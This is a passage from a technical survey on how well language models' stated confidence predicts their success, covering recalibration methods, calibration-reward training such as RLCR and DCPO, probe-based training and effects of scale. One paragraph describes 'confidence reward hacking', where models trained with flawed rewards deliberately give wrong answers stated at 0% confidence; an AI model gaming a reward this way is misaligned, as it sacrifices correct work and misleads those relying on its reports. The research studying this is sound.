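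These effects are usually small, and experiments confirm that recalibration adds almost no information. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, recalibrated the average token probability of programs written by four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted each correction on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every program. For CodeLlama on 378 introductory problems, Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. On BigCodeBench, where CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of the tasks, the score fell from 0.856 to 0.061. Despite these large drops, skill after recalibration was only about 0.001 in each case, which made CodeLlama's forecasts very close to Model A's.

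A ranking can still be somewhat useful when the skill score is near zero. On the introductory problems, 66% of the programs in CodeLlama's most confident tenth passed, compared with 46% overall. On BigCodeBench, however, none of the programs in its most confident quarter passed. CodeLlama was more confident in its failures than in its successes, so accepting only its most confident programs would have been worse than picking at random.

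The household tasks are an even more extreme case. Yang and colleagues asked models after each action whether it had brought the task closer to completion, set it back or changed nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence in these judgements had an AUROC of 0.53, so it carried almost no information about which judgements were correct. An increasing correction still cut its ECE from 0.20 to 0.0003, the lowest in the study, by moving all its forecasts into a single band.

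Researchers sometimes blame recalibration for low resolution. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts on qualities such as politeness and state how likely each rating was to be close to a human's. Platt scaling often cut expected calibration error (ECE) from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but it also squeezed the forecasts into a narrow range near the success rate. The researchers call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling, which keeps forecasts more spread out.

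Spread is different from resolution, though, and their own results favour Platt scaling. For confidence stated by Qwen2.5-7B, the average Brier score was 0.420 before correction, 0.215 after Platt scaling and 0.251 after temperature scaling. The temperature-scaled forecasts varied more, but they were no better than always forecasting 50%, which would score 0.25. A narrow range after Platt scaling usually means that the original forecasts contained little information.

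### Lower forecasts or better ones

Many methods for reducing overconfidence change the prompt, for example by asking a model to criticise its work before giving a forecast. If the original forecasts were too high, anything that lowers them can improve ECE and the Brier score, whether or not the new forecasts separate successes from failures any better. A fair test therefore compares the new forecasts with a recalibrated version of the old ones.

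Kaddour and colleagues made this comparison for their bug hunt. For GPT-5.2-Codex, hunting for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but Platt scaling the ordinary review's forecasts reduced it to 0.01 without any new review. The bug hunt had lowered GPT's forecasts without improving their ranking.

The value of 0.01 probably understates the error that remains after correction. On 100 tasks, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would typically have an ECE of at least 0.04 by chance. The researchers probably fitted the correction and scored it on the same tasks. A correction fitted on other tasks of the same kind would still very likely bring the ECE below 0.30, since forecasting 35% every time would do so.

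Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to rank patches better after the bug hunt, though not significantly. Recalibration could not have improved their rankings, but a bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

Hunting for bugs improved the forecast for one patch, which was meant to make a library catalogue's search return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition to the list of fields and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer hunting for bugs followed the data further, found that the function that builds the final output would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. Recalibration would have lowered every 85% forecast by the same amount.

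Choosing a forecasting method by its calibration error can therefore be a mistake. Kaddour and colleagues also combined GPT's forecasts from before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, while taking the higher gave an ECE of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.68. The lower forecasts look better for someone who will use them as they are, but the higher ones may be better for someone who can recalibrate them. With 100 tasks, though, the difference in AUROC could easily be chance.

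### When a correction stops working

A correction describes how often a model succeeded at past tasks that received a given forecast, and that rate can change when the tasks change. Suppose someone fits Model B's correction on tasks where B succeeds 60% of the time, then gives B the harder tasks from the earlier example. B succeeds at 10% of these overall, and at 28% and 4% in its two groups, but the old correction still forecasts 84% and 36%. B's skill is −1.6, which is better than the −6.7 it would have without correction, but B is making confident errors again.

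In this example, only the constant in the Platt correction needs to change, because B's forecasts are distributed as before among its successes and among its failures. The constant should fall by the difference between the log-odds of the old and new success rates, which is 0.41 − (−2.20), or about 2.6. The new constant is −4.97, and the corrected forecasts become 28% and 4%. This adjustment requires only an estimate of the new success rate, not a new record of outcomes at each forecast value. But harder tasks may also change how well the model ranks them, in which case the whole correction needs refitting.

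Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested how well corrections transfer among three sets of mathematics questions and among five open models. Within one set, isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples. Across sets and models the results were uneven, and a correction that transferred well in one direction often did not in the other. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) treats Platt scaling as a measure of how much a correction could achieve rather than a method ready for use, because the scaling needs known outcomes from the same field as the new forecasts.

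Flexible methods need more of these outcomes. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests on the introductory problems, with about 300 programs for fitting, CodeLlama's average confidence had a skill of −0.020 after isotonic regression and +0.001 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression did slightly worse because it had fitted some of the chance variation in the sample.

Even when the tasks don't change, good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in some groups. Brom and Weigang examined this in typed decision models, which receive a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Software can act on these probabilities directly, for example by sending a customer's message to the billing department. The researchers tested Jev and several versions of an open model called Laya on short user requests. They fitted corrections on 1,000 requests and tested the corrections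 on another 1,000.

In Portuguese, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Laya's multilingual version from 0.110 to 0.045. But among requests about dates and times, ECE was 0.312 after the correction. Small groups inflate ECE by chance, which accounts for some of this and probably for a good part of the difference between 0.045 and the median group's ECE of 0.142. The ECE for dates and times was still more than twice that median. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) addresses such differences by fitting separate corrections to clusters of similar tasks.

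A similar problem affects confidence thresholds. Brom and Weigang used English requests to choose a threshold for Jev above which at least 95% of answers would be correct. When they applied it to 51 other language settings, accuracy above the threshold reached 95% in only eight. Ordinary typing errors could also push accuracy below a target that the model met on clean text.

A threshold chosen on past cases can miss its accuracy target by chance, even when new cases resemble the old ones. Choosing the lowest threshold at which past accuracy reaches the target lets the model handle the most cases, but it favours thresholds that did well by luck. The researchers tested this rule on many samples of 1,000 past cases. For Jev in Portuguese with a 99% target, true accuracy fell short in 39% of samples. With a stricter rule, which requires strong statistical evidence that accuracy exceeds the target,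 it fell short in only 1.4%.

The stricter rule let Jev decide an average of only 338 of every 1,000 cases alone, compared with 848 under the natural rule. The stricter rule also needs a long record of past cases. Under a closely related rule, even a model with no errors above the threshold needs at least 58 past cases there to support a 95% target, and 298 to support a 99% target.

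## What training does to each failure

Training can improve low resolution as well as reduce confident error, because it changes the model itself, whereas recalibration corrects forecasts the model has already made. Which failure training reduces depends on what the model is rewarded for or which examples it learns to imitate.

### Rewards for correct answers only

Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

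Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and states a confidence c, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. This doesn't depend on c, so the expected reward is the same whether the model states 5%, 60% or 99%, and the reward doesn't train it to state an honest probability.

In practice, confidence tends to rise. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics in this way and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. ECE can fall during training just because accuracy improves, so they also used a version that counts only groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

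They explain the rise by noting that a model can earn the maximum reward by always giving the same correct response. Training therefore tends to make responses less varied, and the model may then answer a slightly different question just as uniformly but wrongly. This explains the rise only partly, because spreading probability over several correct responses earns the same reward, and a model can give uniform responses without stating high confidence.

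The effect also appears on topics outside the training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, gave the same model correctness-only training in mathematics. On eight mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 59% to 64% and ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.32. On eight other benchmarks, mostly factual questions, ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52. AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in both groups, so this training mainly affected confident error.

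### Adding a reward for honest confidence

Researchers can give the model a reason to be honest by including its confidence in the reward. A method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90% earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

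p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so the model scores best by reporting its true probability of success. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher when it answers correctly more often.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the negative squared error, a model with a 60% chance of success would average −0.24 by reporting its confidence honestly, but could get the maximum of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. It can also happen if the squared error has too much weight. With double weight, an honest model with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, which is also less than the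 0 it would get for a deliberate mistake with a stated confidence of 0%. Tan and colleagues prove that RLCR's equal weighting avoids this problem, and report that models trained with hackable rewards exploited them on some questions.

RLCR still leaves a model an easy way to raise its reward. Averaged over many questions, the reward is the accuracy b minus the Brier score. Substituting Murphy's identity gives

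average reward = b − (REL − RES + b(1 − b)) = b² + RES − REL

A given reduction in REL is therefore worth as much as an equal increase in RES. The three invented models, which all succeed at 60% of their tasks, would earn the following:

| Model | Current reward | Reward for stating 60% every time | Reward after perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.288 | 0.360 | 0.418 |
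| C | 0.208 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

Model B would score higher than it does now if it forecast 60% on every task, even though it would lose its useful ranking of the tasks. It would score higher still if it kept that ranking and corrected the numbers. But a model can lower all its forecasts by learning only its average success rate, whereas to improve resolution it has to learn which tasks will go wrong.

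### Separating the two objectives

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together causes a conflict. If a model's more confident responses are also more often correct, training for accuracy makes those responses more common and so raises average confidence. When the model is already overconfident, training for calibration pushes average confidence down.

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) has the model reason and answer first, then state its confidence. It trains the reasoning and answer only on correctness, and the stated confidence only on calibration. The target for confidence combines the result of the individual attempt with the share of attempts at the same question that succeeded. This share is a less noisy estimate of the chance of success than a single result.

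The share also matters because DCPO penalises the absolute error of the stated confidence rather than the squared error. If a model has a 70% chance of success and its stated confidence c is compared with a single result, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, or 0.7 − 0.4c. This is lowest at c = 1, so the model does best by stating 100%. Comparing confidence with the success rate of a group of attempts reduces this problem, but Tan and colleagues point out that the method still doesn't guarantee honest reporting.

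Ma and colleagues report that DCPO cut Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 on five mathematics benchmarks. In their tests, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, while RLCR was 4.3% less accurate than DCPO. But combining the rewards, as RLCR does, doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the same base model, RLCR reached 65.3% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for correctness-only training.

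### Better calibration without better ranking

Wang and colleagues tracked RLCR, DCPO and a similar method called CoCA during training. The models became better calibrated, with ECE falling from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14. But they also became worse at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

The researchers attribute this to models trying only a few confidence values. Before training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their confidence was mostly high even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model produces, so it rarely rewards a low forecast on a question the model fails.

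Training's push towards a confidence value equals the probability that the model states it times the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the model's average. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on a question and only ever states 95% or 30%. Stating 30% earns 0.42 more reward on average than stating 95%. If the model states 30% in one attempt out of five, the push towards it is 0.068. If it does so in one attempt out of a hundred, the push is 0.004, about a sixteenth as strong. At that rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts would not include the better value.

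A run on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, fits this explanation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the study of internal probes mentioned earlier, describes training the model on trivia with an RLCR-style reward. Over 437 training steps, its average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, although its accuracy was only 0.69 to 0.81. The model didn't even learn the simple improvement of lowering all its forecasts. The researchers did little tuning, so the run shows that the method can fail but not how often it does.

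Despite the fall in AUROC during training, four of the five calibration-reward methods that Wang and colleagues evaluated on the 16 benchmarks had a higher AUROC in the final tests than before training. The mix of questions may explain part of the difference. Several of the methods trained only on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The benchmarks also include questions that it almost always or almost never solves, which are easier to tell apart.

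The final models' confidence still responded too little to difficulty. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B was 39 percentage points less accurate on a hard mathematics benchmark, MinervaMath, than on an easier one, MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

### Teaching a wider range of forecasts first

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The model first answers each training question 50 times. The researchers then replace the confidence in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not.

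If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its correct responses get a confidence of 80% and its wrong ones get 30%. The average over all 50 is still 60%, the true success rate, but the model has examples that separate its successes from its failures.

The model solves many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the new confidence values are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore select 349 responses for each of 100 confidence values. The model learns to state the new confidence on all of these responses, but to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

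In the table, an arrow shows the change when CalibSFT comes before the method in that row. All the training used mathematics questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other topics | AUROC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
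| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

CalibSFT improved both measures for all five methods. For RLCR, the gain in mathematics AUROC was about ten times the variation between training runs with different random seeds. Accuracy also rose, by a little over one point on average.

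CalibSFT alone roughly halved ECE on other topics but worsened ranking (AUROC) there. Adding reinforcement learning raised AUROC above the untrained model's with every method except C3RL, which left it below.

Lower ECE did not always mean better forecasts. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, DCPO alone had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.59, because its confidence clustered around its overall accuracy, much like Model A's. Adding CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.76 and ECE to 0.136. The Brier score worsened from 0.133 to 0.165, so someone who used the probabilities as stated would prefer DCPO alone, though someone who could recalibrate them might well prefer the version with CalibSFT.

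### Choosing the shape of the reward

RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but other rewards that encourage honest confidence don't. Tan and colleagues describe a family of these rewards. If a model raises its stated confidence slightly from c, its reward for a correct answer rises at a rate of w(c) × (1 − c), and its reward for a wrong answer falls at a rate of w(c) × c. When c equals the true probability of success, the expected gain and loss cancel, so a small change in stated confidence doesn't increase the expected reward.

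The weight w(c) can be any positive function. To prevent deliberate mistakes, the reward at the lowest confidence must also be at least as high for a correct answer as for a wrong one. For RLCR, w(c) is always 2. For correctness-only rewards it is always 0, so confidence doesn't affect the reward. If the weight grows with confidence, overconfidence is penalized more than underconfidence.

The table shows four of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, applied to a model with a 70% chance of success. The last two columns show how much expected reward the model loses by stating 90% or 50% instead of 70%.

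| Reward | If correct | If wrong | Loss at 90% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | (5 ln(4c + 1) − 4c) / 4.05 | (ln(4c + 1) − 4c) / 4.05 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

If a model could learn its exact chance of success on every question, the last three rewards would all lead to the same forecasts. When it can't, the forecasts differ because the choice of reward determines which kind of error is penalized less. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and on questions that require combining several documents, the trained models tended to lean in the expected directions.

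This kind of lean mostly affects REL, and recalibration could often remove it afterwards. But the choice of reward can also affect how much information a model's forecasts contain, as the earlier comparison of scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* suggests.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Researchers can also skip rewards and train a model directly on records of which questions it gets right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer did this with ten fairly small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) to find out what models learn from such training.

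The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. The researchers could therefore read the probability that a model gave to each option. They defined its accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option, and measured its consistency by how concentrated the probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / ln(number of options)

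A model that gives each of four options 25% has a consistency of 0. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 0.01 when the 97% option is wrong.

Before training, the models stated their chance of answering correctly as a percentage. The average correlation between these forecasts and the models' actual accuracy was 0.04. The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights to each model, along with a linear probe that read a forecast from its final internal activations. They trained both to predict the model's accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics left out of training, and it improved for every model and set of questions.

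A correlation of 0.73 means the forecasts account for about half of the variation in accuracy between questions. But some of the improvement may come from using a probe, which can pick up information that models don't state.

On the medical questions, the trained forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). On many questions it reliably chose a wrong option, so its accuracy was far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Yet it never forecast less than 25%, and its forecasts for these questions were often high.

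The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This is probably because the arithmetic test was much closer to the training. The researchers had left out easy multiplication but trained the models on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. The training questions included nothing as similar to the topics left out of the medical and science sets, such as ophthalmology and philosophy.

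Two further tests support this explanation. After training on arithmetic, models' forecasts tracked accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic questions, but tracked consistency more closely on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar a question was to the training questions, the closer the forecast tended to be to the model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

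The forecasts began to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they began to track accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that models first learn to detect how settled their own answer is, which works on any topic, and then learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn.

Consistency still provides resolution on new topics, because models are right more often when their answers are consistent. It gives about the same information as sampling many answers and checking whether they agree, but without having to generate those answers. With either method, an error the model makes every time looks like knowledge, and recalibration can't fix this.

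### Teaching a model to state what a probe finds

Another approach derives the training labels from the model's own activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* does this with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The researchers trained a linear probe on trivia questions to use the activations just before an answer to predict whether it would be right. They then had each model answer the training questions 20 times, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the model's base version on 10,000 of these responses.

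For example, when asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen answered York with a stated confidence of 85%. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66.5%, so the training example kept the wrong answer and reasoning but replaced 85% with 66%. A second model checked that the wording still matched the new number.

The table gives Qwen's results on trivia (TriviaQA) and on three other factual question sets that the training did not use. The REL and RES columns compare the original model's stated confidence with the probe. The second-to-last column shows the best Brier score that recalibration could have achieved, which is UNC minus the stated confidence's RES.

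| Questions | Accuracy | REL, stated | REL, probe | RES, stated | RES, probe | Brier, stated | Best after recalibration | Brier, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.116 | 0.184 | 0.135 | 0.092 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.455 | 0.167 | 0.130 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.207 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.077 | 0.416 | 0.226 | 0.207 |
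| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.480 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.066 | 0.105 |

The probe had a much lower REL than stated confidence on every set, and about twice the resolution or more on the first three. The trained model, which states its confidence in words without the probe, also beat the best possible recalibration on those three, though only narrowly on NQ-open, so it must have gained resolution. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, even the probe had almost no resolution. The trained model was much less overconfident there than before, but it still did worse than always forecasting its success rate.

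On new questions, recalibration would have done much worse than its best case. When the researchers fitted isotonic regression to TriviaQA and applied it to the other three sets, average ECE was 0.27, compared with 0.11 for the trained model.

The probe's estimates were also better training labels than the model's observed success rates, which is surprising because they were less accurate. With ten answers per question, the probe's estimates typically differed from a question's true success rate by 0.19, and the observed rates by 0.08. Yet the model trained on observed rates had an average ECE of 0.23 on the three new sets, twice that of the model trained on the probe's estimates.

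To find out why, the researchers made mixed labels that took the ranking of the training examples from one kind of label and the spread of values from the other. Using the probe's ranking with the spread of the observed success rates gave an ECE of 0.145 on new questions, and the reverse gave 0.233. The gain therefore came mainly from the probe's ranking.

The researchers suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they depend only on information already inside the model. Some differences in observed success have no internal sign, so a model can only memorise them question by question, which doesn't help on new questions. Yax and colleagues' models likewise learned to track accuracy only near their training questions.

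Probe-based training doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors either. In a separate experiment, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. On questions where it chose the same wrong answer every time, average stated confidence was 89% for the original model and 69% for the trained model. Accuracy on these questions was about 5%.

ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number, directly on its squared error. In a single run on the same trivia questions, it ranked answers on the three new sets better than probe-based training did (an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.78), but its ECE was slightly higher. When its responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after probe-based training.

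### How far the gains carry

The table compares the effects on confident error (REL) and resolution (RES). For the trained models, it mostly uses ECE as a proxy for REL and AUROC as a proxy for RES.

| Training | Effect on REL | Effect on RES | On new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Confidence rises, and any gain comes from higher accuracy | Little change | Overconfidence gets worse |
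| RLCR and similar rewards | Large improvement | Ranking can worsen during training, but most final models rank better | Smaller gains in both |
| CalibSFT before such rewards | Further improvement | Clear improvement | Both usually improve, but overconfidence remains on hard factual questions |
| Predicting observed accuracy | Not the focus of Yax and colleagues' tests | Large improvement in ranking | Forecasts follow consistency more than accuracy |
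| Stating a probe's estimate | Large improvement | Clear improvement | Both improve on most factual questions, but RES stays low on obscure facts |

The results of even the better methods depend on how hard the new topic is. With CalibSFT and DCPO, Qwen3-8B's confidence had a skill score of +0.29 on trivia, where the model got 55% of the questions right. On a set of search-engine questions, where the model got 24% right, the skill score was −0.26. This score is far better than the −1.56 from DCPO alone, but still worse than always forecasting 24%.

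A probe's ranking can transfer to a new topic better than its calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that a probe trained on trivia ranked Qwen3-14B's answers on MATH-500 well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but had an ECE of 0.40. Its estimates were far too low for a model that gets about 94% of these problems right. A record of the model's results on the new topic could correct the estimates without retraining the model.

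## What scale and capability do to each failure

Larger models usually get more questions right. This alone can improve their calibration, even if they are no better at recognising their own errors.

### How a fixed forecast becomes better calibrated

Suppose a model forecasts 90% on every task. Its scores change as follows when its success rate rises:

| Success rate | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | Skill |
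|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.410 | −0.64 |
| 60% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.330 | −0.38 |
| 70% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.250 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.170 | −0.06 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.050 | −0.05 |

For a model that always forecasts a 90% chance of success, REL falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and ECE from 0.40 to 0.10 as its actual success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Both improve because the success rate has moved closer to the forecast, which still can't be used to tell which tasks will fail. An evaluator who looked only at these numbers might wrongly think the model had learned to judge its own work. Once the success rate passes 90%, the same forecast is too low.

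The Brier score falls by 0.24 over the same range, but 0.09 of that comes from UNC, which doesn't depend on the forecasts. As with Yates's two diagnosticians, this makes raw Brier scores misleading when accuracy differs. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models with one human tester. The human got 70.5% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6 (0.103). The human's UNC was 0.208, which gives a skill of about 0.50. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right, which gives a UNC of 0.143. A model with that accuracy and the human's Brier score would have a skill of only 0.27.

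Resolution also depends on accuracy, as it did when Model B was given harder tasks. If B instead succeeded at 90% of its tasks and kept its AUROC of 0.75, its RES would fall from 0.058 to 0.009. A model can therefore lose resolution by becoming more capable, even if it ranks its tasks just as well.

### Eleven small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026) reports a pattern close to the fixed forecast. Eleven open models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, and TruthfulQA, where the wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests.

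The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89% | 0.07 | 0.51 | 67% | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 25% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 51% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
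| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Gemma's results on ARC are the clearest case, with ECE falling by about 90% from the smallest model to the largest while AUROC stayed near 0.5. The smallest model's accuracy and ECE add up to 0.94, so its average confidence was probably about 94%. If the largest model had stated 94% on every question, its ECE would have been about 0.05, slightly better than its actual 0.07, so higher accuracy explains the whole improvement.

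Scale improved ranking in some cases. AUROC rose clearly for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on TruthfulQA, but it hardly changed for Llama. These gains may depend on the prompt. When the researcher reworded the request for three models on TruthfulQA, none had an AUROC above 0.58. Qwen2.5 14B had scored 0.63 with the original wording, though some of that drop could be chance. Median confidence stayed at 90–95% with the new wording, although accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

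The correction a model needs depends on the task as well as the model's size. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first leaves a forecast of 90% almost unchanged, while the second lowers it to 56%. For Gemma 3 4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8, respectively. Adjusting for the task alone barely reduced the error. Across the 14 combinations of model and test that temperature scaling could handle, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each test, and 0.072 with one for each model on each test.

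The researcher also looked for confidence thresholds above which there was strong statistical evidence that the error rate would stay below 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations had one. On ARC, the threshold let Qwen2.5 14B answer 99.8% of the questions, but this required almost no self-knowledge, because the model got only 8% of all ARC questions wrong. On TruthfulQA, its confidence ranking helped somewhat, lowering the error rate from 21.5% on the whole test to 14% on the 44% of questions above the threshold.

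### Why studies of scale disagree

Findings differ on whether larger models have more reliable confidence. *BAS* (2026) reports that they generally do. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues also found an advantage for larger models when they asked for estimates of population statistics (*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, 2026). Byun, Corbeil and colleagues found no consistent improvement on questions about medical images (*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, 2026). Xia, Ulmer and colleagues found mild gains that varied between models and between methods of measuring confidence (*Calibration Is Not Enough*, 2026). Hager, Zeng and Andrews compared three models at equal accuracy and found worse Brier scores in the larger ones (*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026).

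| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BAS* | 12, with sizes known for some | Several | ECE and error rates after ranking by confidence | Mostly better |
| Hobor and colleagues | 11 commercial models | Population statistics | How often 95% intervals contained the true value | Better within families |
| Byun and colleagues | 8, from 2 to 38 billion parameters | Medical images | Gap between agreement among 20 answers and accuracy | None |
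| Xia and colleagues | 11, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion | Factual questions | Several scores for nine confidence methods | Mild and inconsistent |
| Hager and colleagues | 3, from 8 to 14 billion | Hard science and mathematics | Brier score of internal probes at equal accuracy | Worse |

The two studies with the most favourable results used measures that improve when accuracy does. One measure in *BAS* is the area under the risk–coverage curve. To calculate it, researchers rank a model's answers by confidence, then average the error rate over larger and larger shares of them, starting with the most confident. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the result equals the overall error rate, so for the model that always forecasts 90%, it would fall from 0.50 to 0.20 if accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. The larger models may also have ranked their answers better, but neither this measure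 nor ECE can show that on its own.

Intervals behave in a similar way. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's estimates were also much more accurate, with a median error of about 23% against Haiku's 91% or so. For a given relative width, an interval centred closer to the true value is more likely to contain it, so Opus's intervals could have contained the true value more often even if Opus was no better at recognising when its estimates were wrong. The models were also estimating facts about the world, not forecasting their own success.

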